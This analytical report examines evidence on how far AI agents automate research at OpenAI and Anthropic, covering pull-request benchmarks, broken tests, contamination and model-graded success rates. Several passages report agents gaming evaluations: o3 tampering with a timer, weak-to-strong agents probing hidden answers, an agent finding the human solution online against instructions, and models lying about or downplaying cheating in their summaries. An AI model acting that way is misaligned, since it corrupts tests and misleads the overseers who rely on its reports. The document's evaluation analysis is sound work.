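| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Epoch AI had suggested using its list this way. The list divides each phase further. Run, for example, treats watching training runs for problems, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping deployed models reliable as separate tasks. Epoch AI tried to split a task wherever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions around tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

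Agent use at OpenAI grew in every category between January and August 2026. Writing code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and has grown since, but technical help and run monitoring have also increased noticeably. High-level planning is still a very small share of the agents' output.

That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, because decisions are short. A researcher can end a month of work with one sentence, while the code for the next experiment may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every decision, planning would account for a small share of their tokens.

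An agent's share of planning can be much larger than its token count suggests. In a study of Claude Code users in general, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. These decisions, such as which approach to take or when a task was finished, are much smaller than choosing what a laboratory should study.

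### From activity to finished software

Two outside studies examined what the extra activity led to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covered 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company gave its staff unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

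The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and subtracted changes that also affected other developers in the same months. This gave a smaller increase, to 1.46 times the output before adoption. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

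Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target gives people a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the number of pull requests overall. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reversions, in which developers undo a merged change, did not rise as a share of pull requests, but a bad change can stay in the codebase for a long time before anyone undoes it. He and colleagues also caution that their checks don't measure how much the added code accomplishes.

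A count of merged pull requests would have shown the rise in output but not the changes in review. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

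In the same study, use of Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. If OpenAI's researchers follow a similar pattern, the rise in their median use from $150 to $600 a day would correspond to a far smaller rise in output.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, because present-day developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently.

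| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to releasing software. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, to about 8.4 times the earlier level, which is very close to Anthropic's figure, but they raised releases by 20%.

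Anthropic's engineers may well get more finished software from their eightfold rise in lines of code than the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study did. That study covered public projects, where many people contribute only occasionally, and it averaged percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average a lot. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose 62% among the most active quarter of developers and 217% among the least active. Still, the comparison shows that lines of code can grow eightfold while finished software grows by a fifth.

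The study explains the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor G:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the earlier stage's output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and eight times as much code raises it by about 26%. Even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing beyond that, because the stage still needs human work.

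The model's most debatable assumption is that human effort is fixed. The company that He and colleagues studied overcame its shortage of reviewers by having AI do much of the reviewing. Output can keep rising if agents review well. Otherwise, the company is accumulating faults that don't yet show up in its count of reversions.

Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose on the first three, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

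Neither study covers the internal software of an AI company, where most research code never goes to customers. The nearest equivalent of a release there would be an improvement that passes testing and becomes part of a main training run. OpenAI describes this as the goal of much of its research, but neither its essay nor Anthropic's includes a count of such improvements.

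## Repeating pull requests that staff have already made

In an internal OpenAI evaluation called OpenAI PRs, models tried to repeat coding work that employees had already finished. This tested more directly whether an agent could have done a particular employee's work, which counts of code and agent hours don't show. The company wanted to know if and when models could automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. It used the scores as evidence on whether a model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, and dropped the test in July 2026 because models were getting too good at it.

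### How the test worked

OpenAI (2025) described the method in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. Each task came from a real pull request in one of the company's internal repositories. The testers restored the code to its state before the employee's change and gave the model a prompt describing the changes to make. The model then worked as an agent, editing files with command-line tools and Python. When it finished, the testers ran hidden unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. An attempt succeeded only if the code passed every test for that task, so partial solutions earned no credit.

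Suppose an employee changed a data-loading program so that it skips damaged files instead of crashing. The agent's task is to write a loader that skips damaged files and records their names. The hidden tests give the agent's loader a folder containing two damaged files, then check that it loads everything else and records both names. The agent's code can pass even if it looks nothing like the employee's.

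Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to cheat, because an agent that could read them might write code that passes them and does nothing else. When METR gave o3 a task to speed up a piece of code, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by making the timer record an implausibly short time.

OpenAI also turned off web browsing because it worried that its internal code would leak onto the internet. This put the agents at some disadvantage, since an engineer can look up an unfamiliar error message.

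OpenAI's description leaves out how many pull requests the test contained, how large they were and how they were chosen. It mentions that people wrote "hints" as well as the prompts and tests, but not what the hints contained or when a model received them. The choice of problems matters a lot because a set of ten-line repairs would be far easier than a set of week-long projects. Every problem also had to be automatically testable, which probably ruled out pull requests that mainly improved documentation or made code easier to read.

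### Scores from o3 to GPT-5.6

In April 2025, o3 succeeded on 44% of attempts and o4-mini on 39%. Both models scored almost perfectly on coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews, so working in a real codebase was evidently much harder for them than solving self-contained problems.

OpenAI listed these results alongside scores for GPT-4o and o1, two models from 2024, but it had copied those scores from earlier system cards and offered them only for reference. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI fixed a grading error that had affected a minority of the problems, and it estimated that the older models might have scored one to five percentage points higher with the fix. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had scored badly because it followed instructions poorly and made mistakes in the format for calling tools. Some of the improvement from o3-mini to o3 may therefore have come from handling the tools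 correctly rather than from better programming.

The test kept its name in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a coding model called GPT-5.2-Codex. By the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was reporting a test called Monorepo-Bench, named after the term for a single repository that holds the code of many projects. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no pull-request test.

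| Model and date | Test | Reported result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 44% and 39% | Corrected grading, in use since o3-mini |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2-Thinking | Same basic steps |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly above the comparison models | New name, and one large internal repository |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None | None | OpenAI dropped the test as "becoming saturated" |

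OpenAI's written results for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 only compare them with other models, and the percentages appear only in charts. OpenAI describes the steps of Monorepo-Bench in almost the same words as those of OpenAI PRs, but doesn't explain how the two are related. If it replaced the problems when it changed the name, a rise or fall in scores between December and April could come from the problems rather than the models.

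The self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card mistakenly names the previous model, concluding that "GPT-5.4 Thinking" did not reach the High threshold. A commenter on *GPT5.5 released*, a forum post about the launch, noticed that OpenAI seemed to have copied the text from the earlier card without changing the name. The commenter also found it strange that the new model had barely improved on the self-improvement tests despite impressive results elsewhere.

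Saturation might explain that. A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to its ceiling for their scores to distinguish them. The ceiling may be well under 100% if some of the problems are faulty, and OpenAI doesn't say what score it regarded as saturated. Still, if the problems stayed much the same, models went from failing more than half of them to scoring near the ceiling in about fifteen months.

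OpenAI still concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, the level of a very capable mid-career research engineer. In its view, then, a model can do nearly everything the pull-request test demands and still be unable to do the job the test was based on. OpenAI replaced the test with what it calls more realistic, end-to-end tasks, such as debugging failed experiments and improving how small models train.

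### What a pass leaves out

An employee has already decided that a change is worth making before the pull request becomes a test problem. The agent never has to choose between several possible changes, or point out that the one in the prompt is a waste of time. This is a large omission for research engineering, because a week of excellent work on the wrong experiment is worth very little.

The prompt can also give the agent part of the solution. Suppose an engineer spends two days finding out why a model's accuracy drops whenever training restarts. She discovers that the program doesn't record which examples it has already used, and fixes this in 15 lines. If her pull request is later made into a test problem with the prompt "save the position in the dataset and restore it when training restarts", an agent could pass in a few minutes without investigating the cause. The problem would be far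 harder if the prompt described only the drop in accuracy. OpenAI's prompts describe "the required changes", which sounds closer to the easier version.

Leaving out review can lower the agent's score. An employee's pull request may go through several rounds of comments before a colleague approves it, but OpenAI graded the agent's first submission. An agent that misses one requirement fails the task, even if it would have fixed the mistake after one comment and a colleague might have found its work very useful.

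The comparison with staff is also weaker than it looks. The employee's solution presumably passes all the tests, because they check for what that employee's change did. OpenAI doesn't report running the same hidden tests on the work of a second employee given the same prompts, who would surely fail some of them. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that o3 was 44% as good as an OpenAI engineer, and even a score of 100% wouldn't have shown that it was as good as one.

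Finally, the tests check what the code does, not how well it fits the surrounding code. An agent might write its own function for reading dates when the codebase already has one. The code would work and pass the unit tests, but a reviewer would probably object because the company would then have two such functions to maintain, and somebody would eventually fix a bug in one and forget the other.

### METR's comparison of tests and human review

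For its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR gave an agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had already completed the tasks, in 1.3 hours on average. The agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and METR checked its solutions with the developers' tests.

The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged that none, including the four that had passed the tests, was ready to merge without substantial extra work.

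All four of those lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. Two had other code quality problems, such as being hard to read or maintain, and one had an error in its core logic that the human authors' tests had missed. Most of these faults are small, and a developer could ask the agent to fix any one of them in a sentence. But each of the 15 pull requests had at least three kinds of fault.

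One task was to write a function that applies another function to each item in a list. The agent got the core logic right, but METR thought the pull request needed about 30 more minutes of work on tests, documentation and formatting. The agent's function also behaved differently from the human version when items were missing from the list. The tests didn't cover that case, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which version was better.

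METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing solutions ready, and an average of 42 minutes per solution across all 15. The original developers took 78 minutes, which suggests that the agent did about two thirds of the work on the four passing solutions and slightly less than half on average across all 15. These figures are very rough because METR's staff estimated the times by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and a developer would also need time to read and understand the agent's code.

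This was a small study of one model in a fairly basic setup. Large open-source projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, because hundreds of people work on them. METR expects agents might do better where standards are looser. Standards for research code inside an AI company are probably looser in many places, especially for code that only one team will use.

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that works much like OpenAI PRs. Its problems are reports of bugs and missing features from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests grade the solutions. Of the 296, 265 had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had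 written each pull request.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They usually thought the rejected ones were close to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about taste. METR used the 68% as a human baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

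Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the tests. The maintainers often objected that a solution had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, but they also found solutions that broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

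The second study is better evidence than the first because its reviewers decide which code these projects accept. But its tasks were much smaller, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study.

The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. It improved on the earlier Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so the gap between test scores and scores under human review may well be smaller for current models. METR found some signs that the human review scores were rising more slowly than test scores, but these signs mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

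If half of o3's successful attempts at OpenAI's pull requests were unfit to merge, its success rate would fall from 44% to 22%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's standards and tasks differ from those of scikit-learn or pytest, two of the projects in METR's study. OpenAI could measure the actual rate by asking the engineers who own the code to review a sample of the passing solutions without knowing who wrote them.

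### When the tests are wrong

METR's studies show how a test score can overstate what an agent has achieved. A score can also understate it when a hidden test rejects a solution that works. OpenAI has found this repeatedly in SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-bench Verified comes from.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that some of the benchmark's tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so it systematically underestimated the models. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and kept 500 for the Verified version.

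The cleaned-up set turned out to have many of the same faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, of three kinds:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
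| Tests check for features the task never mentioned | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem of the first kind, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another problem, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models included only one.

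The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every fair problem and failed these 82 would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote, and progress had slowed, so the leading models may have had few fair problems left to solve.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This differs from OpenAI's finding but is compatible with it, because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. A model can also write a bad solution to a problem whose tests are unfair, and METR's count would not include that problem.

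OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. An automated check followed by closer review identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

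Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too lenient and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best models, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since a model that failed them all could score at most 70%. They may have passed because the tests were lenient, because they guessed what the tests checked for, or because they had seen the answers before.

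OpenAI blames much of this on using pull requests as test material. Developers write a pull request's tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that settled details such as names and formats. The tests weren't meant to judge every other solution. A model that gets only the written description has to guess what the discussion settled.

The same could easily happen with OpenAI's internal pull requests. People wrote the prompts for OpenAI PRs, so they could include any detail the tests required, but the grading error that OpenAI fixed in early 2025 shows that the set still had faults. In 2026, the company also found that another of its internal tests, which used problems that had delayed its own projects, included some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

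The direction of a test's errors matters more in safety testing than in marketing. OpenAI used its pull-request scores to help rule out a dangerous level of ability. For that purpose, failing correct work is a worse error than passing faulty work, because it can make a model look safer than it is. A customer, by contrast, loses money if a lenient test makes a coding agent look better than it is.

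### Models that have already seen the answers

A model may also pass because its training data included the solution. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the release notes of a later version of the software.

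To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for one problem from its identification number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another. As a result, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

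An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test. In its 2025 study, METR told the agent not to look at any code later than its starting point, but in several attempts the agent found the human developer's pull request on GitHub. METR excluded those attempts.

OpenAI's internal code is private, so a model is much less likely to have learned it from the public internet, and the ban on browsing prevented agents from searching for it. But OpenAI could train its models on its own code, and would have good reason to, since this would probably make them more useful to its staff. Its system cards describe the training data as public information, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". This description doesn't mention the company's codebase but could include it.

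It would be fair to train a model on the code as it stood before a pull request, since employees also know their codebase well. But if the training data included the code as it stood afterwards, the model would already have been shown the answer. Scores could then rise from one model to the next simply because the newer model's training data included more of the finished pull requests.

OpenAI could check whether a model has memorized solutions by comparing its scores on pull requests from before and after the end of its training data. A large drop on the newer ones would suggest that it has. But this check gets harder to interpret as agents write more of the company's code. If an agent wrote most of a pull request, a model that repeats it is matching another model's work rather than an employee's.

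## Research tasks and work sessions scored against staff

An agent that repeats a pull request is given a description of the change to make, but researchers usually don't know in advance which change will work. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore also given agents problems where they have to find the method themselves, and have compared the results with what people achieved on the same or a similar task. Both companies also use AI models to grade their employees' real work sessions with agents. Unlike most of the research problems, most sessions have no clear score, so their results depend heavily on the grader and on which sessions the company counts.

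### Making training code run faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a new version of Claude, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. For comparison, Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

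These multiples depend on how slow the code was to begin with. Suppose it takes 520 seconds and Claude gets it down to 10, a 52-fold speedup. If an engineer had already cut the time to 130 seconds before the test began, the same final program would be only a 13-fold speedup. Anthropic makes this point in a footnote and warns readers not to treat the number as a real training speedup. Its engineers have presumably fixed most of the easy inefficiencies in the code that trains Claude, so an agent has much less room to speed it up. A 52-fold speedup in actual training would shorten a three-month run to less than two days.

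Comparing results on the same starting code avoids this problem, so Anthropic puts more weight on the rise from 3 to 52 and on the human result of 4. But Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude worked, how many people it timed (if any), or how far a person would get with more time. Someone who reached 4 in a day might reach 10 by the end of the week. Still, Claude went from slightly below the human result to thirteen times that result in eleven months, and a few more days of human work probably wouldn't close that gap.

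OpenAI has a similar test called NanoGPT, which it describes in the GPT-5.6 system card. An agent gets one powerful chip and has to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI scores the result by the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it runs about 3.6 times as fast as the original. On this scale, a 3-fold speedup scores 67%, a 4-fold speedup 75% and a 52-fold speedup 98%. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup would appear to beat Anthropic's 4-fold human yardstick by 23 percentage points instead of by a factor of thirteen. A researcher waiting for one result cares mainly about the time saved, and once a run takes ten seconds, little time is left to save. A company that wants as many runs as possible from the same chips cares more about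 the speedup factor.

OpenAI also cautions that success on such a small training setup doesn't show that a model could design and operate the company's largest training runs.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Anthropic has also tried agents on an open problem in AI safety. If AI models become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Researchers can study this now by having a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do much better than the weak one.

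Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score a method by how much of the performance gap it recovers:

gap recovered = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and S is the strong model's accuracy when trained with the weak model's help. If W is 60%, C is 80%, and S is 65%, the method recovers a quarter of the gap between W and C.

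Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents had several advantages. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which Wen and colleagues concede effectively let them practice on the final test. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

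Some agents cheated more directly. On a mathematics version of the task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding version, where the strong model had to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of this. They used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to cheat on, and they disqualified the cheating entries they detected.

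People also chose the problem and the way to score it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, explains that the company deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has one objective measure of success, which most safety problems lack. Staff also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents without these vague hints soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 69% of the gap, a little under three times as much as the researchers had. A few sentences from a person therefore seem to have added nearly 30 percentage points. But agents did much worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

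The agents' methods didn't always work in other settings. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human result. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

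The method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 doesn't seem to have been the agents' most effective one, though the company calls it that. In the technical account, Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% of the gap, while another method they describe recovered 93%. They also suspect that they applied the Sonnet 4 method too crudely. One failed trial of a middling method isn't strong evidence that the agents' ideas are useless for large models, but there is no evidence so far that they help.

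### Problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects

OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected large training runs or product launches. The agent gets the code and records of past runs and has to explain what went wrong, such as why a model's performance dropped unexpectedly. This is much closer to research than the test based on OpenAI's pull requests, because the agent has to find the cause before anyone has described a fix.

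Models did very badly on this test. The GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, compares three models, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%. No newer score exists, because OpenAI dropped the test in July after finding that some of the problems weren't solvable under test conditions. It didn't report how many. If half of the problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 12% of the rest.

OpenAI's staff would score 100% on this test, but only because OpenAI chose problems that its staff had eventually solved. They may also have been able to do things the agent couldn't, such as run a new experiment or ask whoever wrote the code. The choice of problems is also unfair to the models if a team was already asking agents for help, because the problems that still took more than a day were the ones the agents had failed to solve.

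OpenAI's models have done much better on another of its tests, which covers research debugging. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In April, OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5. By September the score had risen to 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs out of 41, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In April, then, OpenAI's models could solve about half of the problems in this test and almost none in the other, although both sets came from work that its staff had found difficult.

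The grading may explain some of the difference. When OpenAI looked at how GPT-5.5's debugging results varied with task length, it counted any help that would have got the researcher moving again as a success, including a partial explanation. Even by this generous standard, the model was less reliable on problems that had probably taken people longer.

Some of OpenAI's newer tests don't compare agents with its staff. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours to improve a small open-source model through further training, and gets full marks if the result matches a reference version that has already had such training. In MLE-Bench Revised, which uses machine-learning competitions, OpenAI ranks an agent's solutions against those from an OpenAI setup that used more computing power. A highly ranked solution could be better or worse than an OpenAI researcher's.

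### Success rates in real work

Anthropic also measures how often agents succeed at the work its staff give them. A Claude judge marks a Claude Code session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic classes the tasks as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. On open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. One of these tasks was Claude's search for the debugging flag that was crashing training jobs.

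Nobody gave the same tasks to engineers working without Claude, so there is no human result to compare with the 76%. An engineer might have solved 60% of the tasks in the time available, or nearly all.

OpenAI groups its researchers' tasks by how long it estimates a person would take, but it didn't time anyone doing them. It found that success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026, but it shows the rates only in charts. Over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one intervention, meaning that a person corrected, redirected or took over from the agent.

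OpenAI counts these tasks as successes, whereas Anthropic's rule would exclude any that needed a correction. The companies also seem to treat unclear outcomes differently. OpenAI leaves them out of the calculation, while Anthropic requires clear success. To see how much this can matter, suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed at 50, fail at 20, and leave 30 with no clear outcome. Of the 50 successes, 26 needed an intervention.

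| Unclear outcomes | Successes with an intervention | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Count | 50 ÷ 70 | 71% |
| Count as failures | Count | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Left out | Don't count | 24 ÷ 70 | 34% |
| Count as failures | Don't count | 24 ÷ 100 | 24% |

OpenAI's method corresponds to the 71%, and Anthropic's is probably closest to the 24%. A reader comparing the two companies' published rates could easily mistake the worse agents for the better ones.

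Leaving out unclear outcomes also changes which tasks the success rate covers. A researcher who asks an agent to repair a broken test can easily see whether it worked, but if she asks whether a new training method looks promising, she may not know for months whether the answer was right. The tasks OpenAI excludes are therefore probably more like research than the ones it keeps, but it doesn't report how many it excludes. Its chart of rising success rates also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This reduces noise, but it could also remove the longest tasks if researchers rarely attempt them.

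Success rates can also change because staff give agents different work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of the easier open-ended tasks and 40% of the harder ones. If staff give it equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 65%. If they learn which problems it handles well and make four in five of their requests easier ones, the rate rises to 80% with the same agent. The rate can also fall when a better model comes out and staff start giving it harder problems they used to do themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that changing workloads cause short-term fluctuations. These changes are unlikely to explain a rise of 50 percentage points, but the company could check by running its newest model on a fixed set of tasks from November 2025.

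### When the judge is also a model

Anthropic uses Claude to grade Claude, which is cheap enough to do for a very large number of sessions. But the grader may miss the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent tests a new model partly on examples from the new model's training data, so the model looks better than it is. If Claude tends to overlook this mistake when doing research, it will probably also overlook it when grading research. A model from another company might catch more of these errors, though models trained on similar data may well miss many of the same ones.

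A lenient judge can understate improvement, however. Suppose the judge passes 95% of successful sessions and 20% of failed ones. A true success rate of 8% would then appear as 26%, because the judge passes so many failures, and a true rate of 75% would appear as 76%, because there are fewer failures to pass and the judge also rejects some successes. A real rise of 67 points would be published as 50. If the judge's error rates stayed constant, then, Anthropic's rise would be real and possibly larger than it looks.

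The faults may change if Anthropic replaces the judge with a newer model, or if newer agents get better at making failed work look finished. OpenAI reported a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user. These tests were designed to elicit this behaviour, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary work. But a judge that relied on the agent's summary would pass more bad work from a model that lies more often. OpenAI describes its classifier as "agentic", which suggests that it can investigate a session instead of just reading the summary.

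Employees could check a judge by grading a few hundred sessions themselves, without seeing its verdicts. The company could then publish how often their grades matched the judge's, separately for each difficulty level and each model. Neither Anthropic's essay nor OpenAI's includes such a comparison.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic checked its judge for bias in an experiment on research decisions. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher followed an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the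 researcher had the better idea.

Anthropic chose 129 moments when it knew the researcher had made a poor decision. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and that Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because the comparison includes only poor decisions by researchers, a model could win most of the time and still be a worse researcher overall.

Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's decision had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time. The overall result therefore depends on how many moments of each kind the test includes. If d is the share of moments that are detours, and the model wins 64% of those and 20% of the others, then:

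win rate = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If the researchers' decisions are split equally between detours and strong moves, the model wins 42% of the comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, it wins 24%. It would win half only if about two thirds of the decisions were detours, which is unlikely because researchers who were wrong that often would make little progress. These figures are rough because many real decisions fall between a detour and a strong move, and because Anthropic gives the 20% win rate against strong moves for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview alone.

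The comparison is unfair to the models when the researcher has already made an excellent choice, because the best a model can do is suggest the same thing, which presumably doesn't count as a win. A model that agreed with the researcher 60% of the time and made a better suggestion 20% of the time would be very useful. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model's suggestion was equally good.

In the detour cases, though, the model has an important advantage. The judge knows the researcher's idea led nowhere because the researcher tried it, but can only guess how well the model's untried idea would have worked, and many sensible ideas fail for reasons nobody foresaw.

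The 20% result shows that the judge didn't always prefer Claude's answers, since that would have given Claude a win rate of nearly 100%. A milder bias could still have gone unnoticed. If the judge wrongly gave Claude one in ten of the comparisons it should have lost, true win rates of 60% and 11% would appear as 64% and 20%.

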